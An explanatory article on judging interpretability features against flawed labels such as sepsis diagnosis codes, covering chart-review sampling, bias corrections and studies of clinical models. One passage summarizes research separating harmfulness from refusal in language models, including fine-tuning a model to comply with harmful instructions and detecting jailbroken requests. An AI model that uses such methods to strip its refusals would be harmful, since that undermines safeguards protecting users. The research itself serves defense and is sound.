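These tests all examine what a feature responds to. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the feature, but *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns that edits to SAE features can themselves cause damage.

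An SAE never rebuilds the activations exactly. If $e$ is the part it fails to reproduce, then $h = \hat{h} + e$. A researcher who sets a feature to zero and feeds the decoder's output back into the model also removes $e$, so the result mixes two changes. Adding only the difference avoids this:

$$h' = h + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z),$$

where $z'$ is the edited list of feature values. The survey also recommends controls, including edits that change nothing, edits of the same size in other directions, replacement values that occur naturally, and checks on outputs that the edit should not affect.

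Even a clean intervention may not show what a feature represents if its effect is measured with the same flawed diagnosis codes as the original finding. Removing the "sepsis" feature could make the model less likely to predict a sepsis code whether the feature represented the disease, a doctor's suspicion or a hospital's coding habits.

A researcher can distinguish these explanations by checking the model's other outputs. A model that predicts a patient's future records may predict lactate values, platelet counts and blood pressure as well as codes. Removing a disease feature should make the predicted organ failure less severe, whereas removing a feature for coding habits should change the predicted code but leave the predicted measurements mostly unchanged. The researcher also has to separate predicted test results from predicted test orders, since orders are also paperwork.

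### How researchers separated harmfulness from refusal

A similar problem arises in language models. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, so harmfulness and refusal nearly always occur together, like a disease and its billing code. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a direction that seems to represent harmfulness actually represents refusal.

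They used harmful instructions that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. To separate harmfulness from refusal, they also used harmful instructions that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They then compared the model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the full prompt, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn.

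| | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to refused harmful instructions | Closer to accepted harmless instructions |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to accepted harmless instructions | Closer to refused harmful instructions |

The activations grouped by harmfulness at the first point and by the model's response at the second. Zhao and colleagues report that the directions for harmfulness and response in Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in five model families.

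Zhao and colleagues then intervened on both directions. Pushing the activations for a harmless instruction along either one made the model refuse, so the refusal rate could not distinguish them. They needed a task where harmfulness and refusal would lead to different answers. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless instruction, pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

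They also ran something close to a rule-change test by fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions. Its responses changed, but its internal signal of harmfulness hardly did. A detector built on that signal identified 75% of the harmful requests that had persuaded Qwen2 to comply, while Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content, identified 17.8%.

In the comments on their post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers confirm that "refusal" in the question task means answering "No". This weakens the test, because the refusal direction may only encourage words that often begin a refusal. They also expect that the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline to respond if it weren't told to choose between two answers.

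Even after harmfulness is separated from refusal, a harmfulness direction can pick up other differences between harmful and harmless instructions, because it is the difference between their average activations. In 71 of 75 training runs described in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the token that ended the instruction explained the strength of such a direction. Paired edits that keep the ending fixed would test for this.

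A hospital version of the four groups would include patients with sepsis but no sepsis code, and patients with the code but no sepsis. Doctors would have to find both groups by reading charts, because the codes alone cannot identify them. If a feature has similar values for uncoded and coded sepsis patients, it follows the disease.

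## Reviewing a sample of cases and estimating the true score

One doctor spending half an hour on each chart would need about two and a half years to review 10,000 hospital stays. A few hundred charts are often enough to estimate a feature's true score if the researcher draws them at random from known groups and weights the results by group size.

### Choosing the charts and reading them

The researcher should fix the feature's threshold before the review, using other patients. The review then has five steps.

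1. Define the condition in writing. "Sepsis" is too vague, but "an infection with new damage to at least one organ, judged from measurements and treatment" gives reviewers something to apply. The definition also needs a rule for unclear cases. The FDA, the US agency that regulates medical tests, recommends creating such a standard independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects specimens.

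2. Sort all the patients into four cells, according to whether the feature is on and whether they have the code, and draw a random sample from each cell.

3. Shuffle the charts and hide both the code and the feature's value. Reviewers who know that a patient has a sepsis code may look harder for sepsis.

4. Have two reviewers judge each chart separately, and a third settle their disagreements. Record how often the first two disagreed in each cell.

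5. Multiply the share of confirmed cases in each cell by the number of patients in that cell.

Sampling by cell ensures that reviewers see enough charts from the small cells. A simple random sample of 400 from the 10,000 patients in the example below would include about 349 with neither the feature nor the code and only 11 with the code alone.

### From 400 charts to a true score

Suppose reviewers read 100 charts from each cell.

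| Cell | Patients | Charts reviewed | Sepsis confirmed | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature and code | 400 | 100 | 95 | 380 |
| Feature only | 600 | 100 | 70 | 420 |
| Code only | 280 | 100 | 40 | 112 |
| Neither | 8,720 | 100 | 2 | 174 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 207 | 1,086 |

If $N_c$ is the number of patients in cell $c$ and $p_c$ is the share that reviewers confirmed, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{\text{feature on}} N_c\,p_c}{\sum_{\text{feature on}} N_c}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{\sum_{\text{feature on}} N_c\,p_c}{\sum_{\text{all cells}} N_c\,p_c}.$$

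The feature is on for 1,000 patients, and an estimated 800 of them have sepsis.

| Score | Against the code | Estimated from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| F1 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

Most of the 600 apparent false alarms were patients with sepsis whom the coders had missed.

Without the weighting, the same charts would give a sensitivity of 165/207, or 0.80, and a sepsis rate of half of all patients, when the weighted estimate is 11%.

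The review also shows whether the feature and the code share errors. Among patients with sepsis, the feature is on for 77% of those with the code and 71% of those without it, so the two are slightly likely to miss the same patients. Among patients without sepsis, the feature is on for 11% of those with the code and 2% of those without it. The feature therefore shares some of the coders' false positives, though it also detects many cases they missed.

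A researcher can use the same charts to estimate AUC by giving each patient a weight $w$, the number of patients that the chart stands for. Here the weights are 4, 6, 2.8 and 87.2. For every pair of a confirmed case $i$ and a non-case $j$, the pair counts $w_i w_j$ times:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\,[\text{feature is higher for } i]}{\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j},$$

where the bracket is 1 if true, 0 if false and 0.5 for a tie. With these weights, the charts can also score other features. But a feature chosen for its score on these charts needs a new sample to check it.

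### Cases that both the feature and the code missed

The precision estimate is fairly secure, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.74 to 0.86. Sensitivity is much less certain because it depends on the 8,720 patients with neither the feature nor the code. Each of the two cases that reviewers found in that group represents about 87 patients. Finding one case instead of two would have raised the estimated sensitivity to 0.80, and finding three would have lowered it to 0.68.

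The exact 95% interval for 2 cases in 100 charts is 0.24% to 7.0%, or 21 to 614 missed patients. Sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.86, even if the numbers in the other three cells were exactly right. If the review found no cases in 100 charts, the interval would still reach 3.6%, and sensitivity could be as low as 0.65.

| Charts reviewed in the "neither" cell | Cases found | Range for sensitivity |
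|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.52–0.86 |
| 250 | 5 | 0.61–0.83 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.68–0.79 |

A researcher who can review only 400 charts might therefore take 250 from this cell and 50 from each of the others. The interval for precision would then be wider, about 0.72 to 0.88.

Reviewers can also divide the large cell by a measure of risk that is easy to obtain, such as abnormal lab results. Suppose the riskiest tenth of the 8,720 patients contains 150 of the 174 missed cases. If reviewers draw 200 charts at random from the whole cell, the standard error of the estimated number of missed cases is about 86. Drawing 100 from the riskiest tenth and 100 from the rest reduces it to about 55, which would take about 500 charts if they were drawn at random from the whole cell.

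*Performance of weakly-supervised electronic health record-based phenotyping methods in rare-outcome settings* (Hong, Nelson and Williamson, 2026) tries a design of this kind on 1,028 health care encounters with possible anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The researchers used algorithms to estimate the probability that each patient had had anaphylaxis, then chose 80 encounters from the top tenth, 80 from the bottom tenth and 40 from the middle. Notes for the chosen encounters mentioned anaphylaxis 4.8 to 6.6 times on average, depending on the algorithm, versus 3.1 times in a random sample. No one reviewed the chosen charts for the study, so it doesn't show whether they contained more true cases.

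Each of the 40 charts from the middle group would stand for about 20 of its roughly 820 encounters, while each chart from the top or bottom tenth would stand for little more than one. A researcher using this design to estimate sensitivity would need to weight the charts accordingly, and a few unexpected cases in the middle group could change the estimate considerably.

Interpretability researchers have used the same idea to reduce labeling costs. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured how well short descriptions matched the activity of units in image models. Earlier studies had shown raters only the images that activated a unit most strongly, so those studies could not find images that fit the description but left the unit inactive. Having three people label every image would have cost about $600 per description. They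 instead used another model to guess which images fit the description, showed raters mostly images where both that guess and the unit's activity were high, and weighted the ratings to correct for this selection. This took about a thirtieth as many ratings as random sampling for the same accuracy.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

It is tempting to review only the 880 patients about whom the feature and the code disagree, and to assume that the two are right wherever they agree. Medical statisticians call this discrepant analysis. In the worked example, it would count all 400 patients in the first cell as cases and none of the 8,720 in the last:

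$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{400+420}{400+420+112} = 0.88.$$

The true figure is 0.74. Most of the error comes from leaving out the 174 patients whom both the feature and the code missed. Precision comes out at 0.82, close to the true 0.80, because nearly all the patients in the first cell have sepsis.

The FDA knows of no scientifically valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disagreements alone, even with a perfect reference for resolving them, so reviewers must also check at least some of the agreements. The disagreements do show whether the feature or the code is right more often. Here, reviewers would agree with the feature on about 588 of the 880 patients and with the code on the other 292, but these counts don't show how many cases both missed.

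Subtil and colleagues are less dismissive of discrepant analysis. They note that it uses the test under study to construct its own reference, but found that it was often the least biased of several imperfect methods. Their main example compares a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity to two others, each with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity, when 10% of people have the disease. If all errors are independent, their formulas give the following results.

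| Reference | Apparent sensitivity of the 90% test |
|---|---|
| One weaker test | 56% |
| Positive if either weaker test is positive | 49% |
| Positive if both weaker tests are positive | 85% |
| Discrepant analysis, with the second weaker test settling disagreements | 94% |

In the sepsis example, using the code alone underestimates sensitivity by 0.15, and discrepant analysis overestimates it by 0.14. Reviewing a random sample of the agreements avoids both errors and takes little extra work. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits this design to Meier (1998) and provides estimates and approximate confidence intervals for it that do not require independent errors.

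Researchers sometimes review everyone with the feature or the code but nobody with neither. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, notes that confirmation in medical studies is usually limited to people with at least one positive result. If the feature and the code miss cases independently, the researcher can estimate the number that both missed:

$$\frac{\text{feature only}\times\text{code only}}{\text{both}} = \frac{420\times112}{380} \approx 124.$$

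The review of all four cells put the number at 174. The estimate of 124 is too low because the feature and the code tend to miss the same patients. It gives a sensitivity of 0.77, which is much closer than discrepant analysis gets, but only because the feature and the code share few of their misses in this example.

### A grammar dataset with many wrong labels

Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that seemed to be more accurate than the labels in CoLA, a dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The feature responded to ungrammatical sentences and had an AUC of 0.76. The researchers read sentences that were labelled grammatical but activated the feature, and found that many were ungrammatical.

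Those sentences all came from one cell, so reading them could show that some labels were wrong but not how many. The researchers then drew 1,000 sentences at random and had three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, judge each one. The majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. In an earlier check by the dataset's creators, native speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels they checked.

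The gap between 25% and 13% means that, if the native speakers were right and the two samples were similar, the language models' vote was wrong about at least 12% of the sentences. The models may, for example, apply stricter rules than most speakers do. No human reviewed the sentences where the vote and the labels differed, so the true share of wrong labels is uncertain.

The researchers also scored the feature against the vote. Using the original labels, they trained one classifier on this feature alone, one on 128 SAE features, and a logistic regression on the model's activations. All three agreed with the vote about as often as the original labels did. On the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the single-feature classifier did best and the logistic regression did worst.

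This result is less impressive than it sounds. If two classifiers have the same overall accuracy and one does better on the mislabelled sentences, it must do worse on the others. The single feature matched the labels less often in both groups, which improved its accuracy only where the labels were wrong.

A simple baseline could also find the label errors. Most of the sentences that were labeled grammatical but that the logistic regression classified as ungrammatical were in fact ungrammatical. The case shows that a feature's apparent errors are worth reading, but not that an SAE is needed to find label errors.

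### Mistakes that reviewers make

A chart review replaces one imperfect reference with another, because charts contain only what staff noticed and measured. If nobody ordered a lactate test or recorded the patient's confusion, even a careful reviewer may have no evidence of organ failure. What reviewers find also depends on how long they spend on each chart.

A more serious problem is that the reviewer may read the same note as the coder and the model. If a doctor wrongly wrote "sepsis", the mistake can appear in the code, the feature and the reviewer's judgement, and a paperwork feature will appear to have high precision. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking reviewers for one judgement based on the measurements alone and a second after they have seen the doctor's notes. If a feature scores much better against the second judgement than the first, it probably follows the notes.

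Small error rates matter most in the "neither" cell, where nearly everyone is healthy. If one of the two cases found there was a reviewer's mistake, the estimated sensitivity would rise from 0.74 to 0.80. Two reviewers can agree on 98 of 100 charts in this cell even if neither identified a single true case. Researchers can test the reviewers by mixing in some charts with known sepsis, much as Tonneau and colleagues hid known examples in their annotators' batches.

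A majority vote does not always fix the problem. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that their paid raters were wrong about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as lizards. Suppose a concept is present in 1% of images and two of three raters say they see it. If raters make mistakes independently, the chance that it is there is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.87^2\times0.13}{0.01\times0.87^2\times0.13+0.99\times0.13^2\times0.87} = 6\%.$$

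If all three raters say so, the chance is 75%. Oikarinen and colleagues used probabilities calculated this way instead of majority votes and needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy. They could use a fixed 1% or another model's estimate for the image as the starting probability.

Language models can review thousands of charts cheaply, but they may make the same errors as the feature under test. For example, a language-model feature and a language-model reviewer may both respond to the word "sepsis" and miss a slow rise in creatinine. Using several models trained on similar text does not remove this risk. Researchers who use a language-model reviewer should have clinicians check a random sample of its answers from all four cells, including high-confidence answers.

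### When there is no right answer to find

Reviewers cannot always decide whether a patient had sepsis. Dropping the unclear charts would bias the result, so the FDA suggests calculating the scores twice, once with unclear results counted as positive and once as negative. Suppose reviewers of the 100 charts in the "neither" cell found two cases and were unsure about another three. Sensitivity would be 0.74 if those three patients did not have sepsis and 0.59 if they did.

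For contested concepts such as hate speech, an expert panel can write criteria that serve as the reference standard, and the score then measures agreement with those criteria. If no panel can agree on criteria, the FDA recommends reporting "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. The calculation is the same, but the terms do not imply that the comparison label is correct.

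Agreement between the feature and the code depends on which group of patients is the denominator. In the worked example, the feature is on for 59% of patients with the code, but only 40% of patients with the feature on have the code.

### Correcting a score when the label's accuracy is known

Someone may already have reviewed charts to measure how accurate a code is. If that study covers similar patients and the errors are independent, the researcher can reverse the formulas for apparent scores. Solving them for the true sensitivity gives

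$$\text{Se} = \frac{\text{NPV}\times\text{Se}_{\text{apparent}} - (1-\text{PPV})\times(1-\text{Sp}_{\text{apparent}})}{\text{PPV}+\text{NPV}-1}.$$

In the worked example, the code has a PPV of 72.4% and an NPV of 93.6%. The feature's apparent sensitivity and specificity are 58.8% and 93.6%. The formula estimates a true sensitivity of 0.81 and a precision of 0.88, whereas the review gave 0.74 and 0.80. The correction overshoots because it assumes that all agreement beyond chance between the feature and the code reflects the disease, when some of it comes from shared errors.

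Error rates borrowed from another hospital can also give impossible answers. If the code's specificity were 93%, coders would give false codes to about 700 of 10,000 patients without sepsis. Only 680 patients in the example have the code, so the estimated number with sepsis would be negative. An impossible answer shows that the borrowed figure is wrong for these patients, but a smaller error in the figure can produce a wrong answer that looks plausible.

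### Latent class models

Latent class models estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests without a reference standard. They treat the true condition as an unobserved variable and find the error rates that best explain how often the tests agree.

The best-known version comes from Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. It needs two tests and two populations with different rates of disease. If $\pi_g$ is the share of population $g$ with the disease, the chance that both tests are positive is

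$$\pi_g\,\text{Se}_1\text{Se}_2 + (1-\pi_g)(1-\text{Sp}_1)(1-\text{Sp}_2),$$

and there are similar expressions for the other three combinations of results. There are six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two rates of disease. Each population supplies three independent proportions, since the four must add up to 1, so there are just enough data to solve for all six.

Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer tine test. They used data from 555 people tested in a school district and 1,322 tested at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis.

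| | Mantoux | Tine |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, estimated by the model | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Missed cases, estimated by the model | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Missed cases among 362 patients with positive cultures | 3.0% | 3.3% |

The bottom two rows agree well, which is encouraging, but the patients with positive cultures came from the same sanatorium study, and the comparison does not test the false-positive rates.

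*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists the method's assumptions: there are at least two populations, the tests have the same sensitivity and specificity in each, and their errors are independent. The last two assumptions are doubtful if the tests are a feature and a diagnosis code and the populations are two hospitals. Coders at different hospitals have different error rates, and the feature may share the code's errors. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example is doubtful by that standard, because both skin tests depend on the same immune reaction.

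Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied what happens when tests' errors are not independent. Two tests that share errors look more accurate than they are, and an independent third test looks less accurate. An extreme case would be a latent class model fitted to a diagnosis code, a paperwork feature that always matches the code, and a definition of sepsis based on lab results. The code and the feature would both appear perfect, and every disagreement would appear to be an error in the lab-based definition.

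More elaborate models allow for shared errors, but the data often can't show which model is right. The FDA warns that different models can fit equally well and still give very different estimates of sensitivity, and it recommends reporting results from several models.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap predictions with a small number of human reviews. The researcher calculates the answer from the predictions, measures how far they are off in a random reviewed sample, and subtracts the error. To estimate the share of patients with sepsis in a group of $N$, of whom clinicians have reviewed $n$ at random, the formula is

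$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all patients}} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{reviewed}} (y_i - f_i),$$

where $f_i$ is the prediction for patient $i$ and $y_i$ is the clinicians' judgement.

Suppose a language model reads all 8,720 charts in the "neither" cell and marks 218 of them, or 2.5%, as sepsis. Clinicians review a random 400. They find eight cases, including one that the language model missed, and reject three that it had marked. In this sample, the language model overcounted by 2 in 400, or 0.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from 2.5% leaves 2.0%, or about 174 patients.

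The clinicians' 400 reviews alone would have given the same estimate, but with a standard error of about 61 patients, compared with 44 for the combined method. Adding the language model's predictions therefore improved precision about as much as doubling the number of reviews would have. This gain depends on accurate predictions. The language model was wrong about four of the 400 patients, while eight had sepsis. If it had been wrong about more than eight, this formula would have given a less precise estimate than the clinicians' reviews alone.

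The predictions can share errors with the feature without biasing the estimate, because the reviewed sample measures those errors. But the sample must be random, and the method treats the clinicians' judgements as correct.

### Bounds that allow for shared errors

If a researcher knows how accurate a label is but cannot review any charts, the safest approach is to calculate every true score that fits the data. Obradović derives the narrowest possible range without assuming anything about how the errors are related. For sensitivity, this means finding the smallest and largest number of the test's positive results that could be true.

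For example, Obradović reanalysed Abbott's BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test. The final study covered 460 people tested within a week of their first symptoms and used a PCR test as the reference.

| | PCR positive | PCR negative |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid test positive | 99 | 5 |
| Rapid test negative | 18 | 338 |

The rapid test missed 18 of the 117 infections that PCR found, an apparent false negative rate of 15.4%. The rate in interim results had been 8.3%, which was still widely cited. But PCR misses some infections too. Obradović assumes that PCR has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 100%, based on studies that followed up people whose first PCR test was negative.

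In that case, the 117 positive results imply 130 infections, of which PCR missed 13. The rapid test certainly detected 99 of the 130. It may also have detected up to five of the 13 that PCR missed, because five people had a positive rapid test and a negative PCR. Since it found between 99 and 104 infections, Obradović estimates that the true false negative rate is between 20% and 23.9%, which is 2.4 to 2.9 times the interim figure.

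The same table gives evidence that the two tests' errors were not independent. If they had been, the rapid test should have detected about 11 of the 13 infections that PCR missed, but only five people had a positive rapid test and a negative PCR.

A researcher can narrow the range by assuming a "tendency to wrongly agree", which here means that the rapid test missed at least half of the infections that PCR missed. In the study above, this assumption doesn't change the range, because five is already fewer than half of 13. In another study, of 877 people without symptoms, it narrows the range for sensitivity from 61.9–71.2% to 61.9–66.9%.

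The method is much less useful for the sepsis feature. Suppose the researcher knows the code's true sensitivity (45%) and specificity (98%) but has no reviewed charts. These figures imply about 492 correct codes, 188 false codes and 594 sepsis cases without a code. Of the 400 patients with both the feature and the code, at least 212 must have sepsis, and all 400 could. Of the 600 patients with the feature alone, between none and 594 could have it. The feature's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 92%.

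The range is so wide because coders missed more than half of the cases, whereas PCR misses about a tenth. Assuming that the feature and the code tend to miss the same sepsis patients would lower the upper limit to 64%, below the 74% that the review found. The assumption is false here because the feature is on for most of the sepsis patients whom coders missed. The same assumption is reasonable for two swabs from the same nostril, but a researcher would need a similar reason to believe it about a feature and a code.

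Obradović's method also works when the reference's accuracy is known only approximately. The researcher repeats the calculation for every plausible pair of sensitivity and specificity and reports the range of results. Unlike a direct comparison with the label, the method can show that a feature may be more accurate than the label.

### What to report

Readers need enough detail to recalculate the score and judge how much to trust it. The FDA asks for the full two-by-two table, scores as both fractions and percentages, confidence intervals, results by site and subgroup, and a count of everyone left out. A report comparing a feature with an administrative label should also describe the label and the review.

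| Item | What the sepsis example would state |
|---|---|
| Claim | The feature detects sepsis under the written definition, which the report gives in full |
| Label | Explicit sepsis codes in any position, with the hospitals, years and ICD version |
| Feature | How the researcher found it, how many others they tried, and the threshold they fixed before the review |
| Input | Whether the model received codes, the doctor's diagnosis or events after discharge |
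| Counts | 400 with both, 600 with the feature only, 280 with the code only, 8,720 with neither |
| Review | 100 random charts per cell, with 95, 70, 40 and 2 confirmed |
| Reviewers | Their training, what they saw, what the researcher hid, how often they disagreed and how many charts were unclear |
| Apparent scores | Precision 400/1,000 (40%), sensitivity 400/680 (59%) |
| Estimated true scores | Precision 0.80 (0.74–0.86), sensitivity 0.74 (at least as uncertain as 0.52–0.86) |
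| Shared errors | Feature on for 11% of patients with a false code and 2% of other patients without sepsis |
| Assumptions | None about independence; for a corrected score, the source of the label's error rates and the result if they are wrong |

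## What studies of clinical models have shown with diagnosis codes

Researchers who study clinical models use diagnosis codes as the output a model should produce, as a check on features found without using the codes, or as outcomes that features should predict. Coding errors seriously undermine some of these uses but don't harm others.

### Explaining a model that assigns codes

Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, studied a language model that reads hospital notes and assigns ICD codes. They used 38,427 notes for training and 8,750 for testing, all from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of MIMIC-IV. For each code, the model gives every word in the note a weight, and the weights sometimes highlight words with no medical meaning. For example, the model highlighted the word "and" for the surgical wound infection code. Using an SAE trained on the model's activations, they found that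 the activations for "and" in that sentence contained a feature connected with wounds that fail to heal, which could explain the highlighting.

The researchers linked features to codes by removing one feature at a time from a token's activations and measuring how far each code's predicted probability fell. This compares the feature with the model's own predictions, the right reference for explaining why it predicts a code. If hospital coders often assigned the code wrongly, the model may have learned their mistakes, but the feature would still explain its predictions.

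The results are weaker than the method. The table shows what happened when the researchers removed different things from the highlighted words.

| Removed | Fall in the top code's probability | Total change in all other codes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.837 | 2.568 | 0.326 |
| Principal components | 0.834 | 2.628 | 0.318 |
| The whole word | 0.834 | 2.640 | 0.316 |

A higher ratio means a more selective effect. Removing SAE features was only slightly more selective than deleting the word.

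The SAE did better at explaining highlighted words such as "and". For 91% of them, the predicted code was among the ten codes most strongly linked to one of the word's active features, compared with 61% for the model's individual units and 37% for random directions. But the researchers appear to have built the links from the same 8,000 notes that supplied the words, so the test provides little evidence of how well the SAE would do on new notes.

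A physician and a medical trainee found many of the features hard to understand. In each trial, they saw five words, four that strongly activated a feature and one that did not, and had to find the odd one out. They succeeded 49% of the time for one type of SAE, 56% for another and 44% for random directions. With 100 trials each, even the gap between 56% and 44% could be chance.

Wu, Wu and Sun have good evidence that their features influence the codes this model predicts, but much weaker evidence that people can interpret those features. A feature they call "depression" raises the probability of a depression code. Someone checking a coding tool needs to know that, but it doesn't show that the feature can find patients with depression.

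### A model whose concepts differ from the ICD

*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* studies a model trained on sequences of events from MIMIC-IV. The researchers had a language model describe the SAE features and concluded that the clinical model had learned a set of concepts distinct from the ICD. Some features appeared to match known syndromes. To validate the features, the researchers showed that they align with held-out disease categories built from ICD codes.

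Both findings can be true, because a model can divide patients quite differently from the ICD and still have features that predict ICD categories well. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients have heart failure, another 500 have kidney failure, and a feature is on for exactly those 1,000. The feature stands for neither diagnosis, and its precision is only 0.50 for each, yet its AUC is 0.97 against either one.

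If a researcher treats a good match with the ICD as validation and a poor match as a sign that the model has its own concepts, no result can count against the features. The researcher could avoid this by stating in advance which features should match which categories. Repeating the analysis with new SAEs would also help. When Sainsbury and colleagues did this for another MIMIC-IV model, only about a fifth of the features in one layer recurred. Part of what looks like the model's own system of concepts may therefore come from a single SAE training run.

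The interpretation of this agreement also depends on whether the model received diagnosis codes as input. MIMIC-IV stores a list of codes for each hospital encounter (*Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models*, 2026), so they are easy to include. If the input contained codes, a feature could match a category just by responding to them, even if the categories were kept out of the feature analysis. Features could also follow treatment instead of disease, even without codes in the input. Deleting all diagnosis codes from the test patients' records and scoring the features again would show how much of the match depends on the codes.

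The study's other check is an intervention in which changing some features altered others later in the network. This is evidence about how the model combines information, but not about whether the ICD categories describe the patients correctly.

### Features that predict later diagnoses

Holland and colleagues used diagnosis codes as outcomes in *Glyph*. Their data included 20,391 abdominal CT scans, taken between 2012 and 2018, from 14,652 patients at Stanford's main hospital. They used a separate model and SAE for each of three data types: the scans, the radiology reports and the lab results. To define the outcomes, they combined 16,553 ICD codes into 1,692 "phecodes", research categories that each cover one condition.

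A patient counted as a case if the first code for a condition appeared one to four years after the scan. Controls had at least four years of follow-up and never received the code. Holland and colleagues point out that the code's date records when a diagnosis entered the system, so a feature may detect a disease that was already present but undocumented. A patient whose disease was never coded is wrongly counted as a control.

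For outcomes, they took the 150 of 1,278 phecodes that the three models' outputs predicted best, then removed nine that did not describe diseases, which left 141. This favours predictable codes regardless of why they are predictable. A code given mostly to patients who have frequent tests could rank above one that closely follows an illness the models cannot detect.

The researchers fitted a logistic regression for each feature-outcome pair and reported the odds ratio for an increase of one standard deviation in the feature. With 604,185 pairs to test, they accepted only results with a p-value below 0.05/604,185, or about 0.00000008. That left 4,463 associations involving 397 features, with a median odds ratio of 1.45. They then repeated the test on other patients without retraining anything.

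| Test group | Patients | Associations tested | Associations that held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other patients at Stanford's main hospital | 3,667 | 4,463 | 3,095 (69.3%) |
| A community hospital | 17,224 | 4,463 | 3,314 (74.3%) |
| Four Mayo Clinic hospitals, scans and reports only | 6,085 | 3,109 | 1,701 (54.7%) |

An association counted as replicated if it had the same direction and was statistically significant under a looser threshold. More associations replicated at the community hospital than at Stanford itself, probably because the community hospital supplied almost five times as many patients. The analysis treated every scan as independent, although the 6,085 Mayo patients had 14,199 scans. Repeated scans of the same person add less evidence than scans of different people, so the p-values are somewhat too small.

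### What replication at other US hospitals rules out

Because so many associations replicated, few are likely to be due to chance or to depend entirely on Stanford's practices. But replication within the US cannot rule out causes common to hospitals there. For example, people who frequently see doctors have more chances to receive almost any diagnosis, whether in California or at the Mayo Clinic. A feature that identified these people would predict many codes and would replicate well.

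A feature from the radiology reports that responds to metastatic cancer had 32 associations with later diagnoses, including wasting, low blood counts and septic shock. Of these, 25 replicated among the other Stanford patients and 26 at the community hospital, but none did at the Mayo Clinic. Holland and colleagues think differences in coding practices are the likely reason.

The feature still seemed to work on the Mayo reports, because a language model could use its description to tell which ones activated it. This supports the explanation that coding differences removed the associations, although the Mayo patients may also have differed in their cancers or treatment. If coding differences can remove all 32 associations, shared coding habits could also help other associations replicate.

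A test across national coding systems would rule out more. *Glyph* has no such test, but *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes one for a prediction model. The researchers trained the model on lab results, with outcomes from Germany's version of ICD-10, then ran it on American patients without retraining. The model's median AUC across complications was 0.740 on the original test patients. For kidney disease, which transferred comparatively well, the AUC was 0.694 on MIMIC-IV and 0.668 in an American study of myeloma patients.

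A habit found only in German hospitals could not explain those American results. But kidney disease is a favourable case, because doctors in both countries diagnose it largely from the same blood tests. The result is weaker evidence about sepsis, whose coding depends more on a doctor's judgement and wording.

### Adjusting for illness and for record-keeping

Many features predicted later diagnoses because they marked patients who were already ill. For example, fluid in the abdomen may appear to predict liver cancer because cirrhosis can lead to both. To adjust for this, Holland and colleagues used the model

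$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) = \theta T + r(W),$$

where $Y$ is the later diagnosis, $T$ is the feature's value, $W$ is the set of confounders, and $r$ is a flexible function fitted by machine learning. The adjusted effect of the feature is $\theta$. The confounders were age, sex, race, body mass index, smoking, alcohol use and up to ten other features associated with the outcome.

At the original site, 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8%) survived. The feature for abdominal fluid lost 54 of its 68 associations. A feature for cirrhosis kept most of its associations with later liver disease, including liver cancer, as doctors would expect.

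The six patient characteristics do not include the number of visits, the insurer or the number of diagnoses a patient usually receives. The other features might capture some of this indirectly, but the adjustment accounts for differences in illness much better than differences in record-keeping. Holland and colleagues acknowledge this problem for two lab features based on heart tracings, which they say may reflect tests ordered because a doctor already suspected heart disease.

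The image feature I87 most needs checking. It was associated with 96 of the 141 outcomes, across all 11 disease groups, and 52 of those associations remained after adjustment. Holland and colleagues suggest that it may be a previously unrecognised sign of disease throughout the body. When they covered parts of the scans of 15 patients, I87 depended most on the liver, spleen, duodenum and nearby veins, so it seems to respond to anatomy. It was also correlated with earlier gallbladder removal. The researchers found that the surgery did not explain I87's associations, but they did not test whether patients with the feature simply had more contact with doctors.

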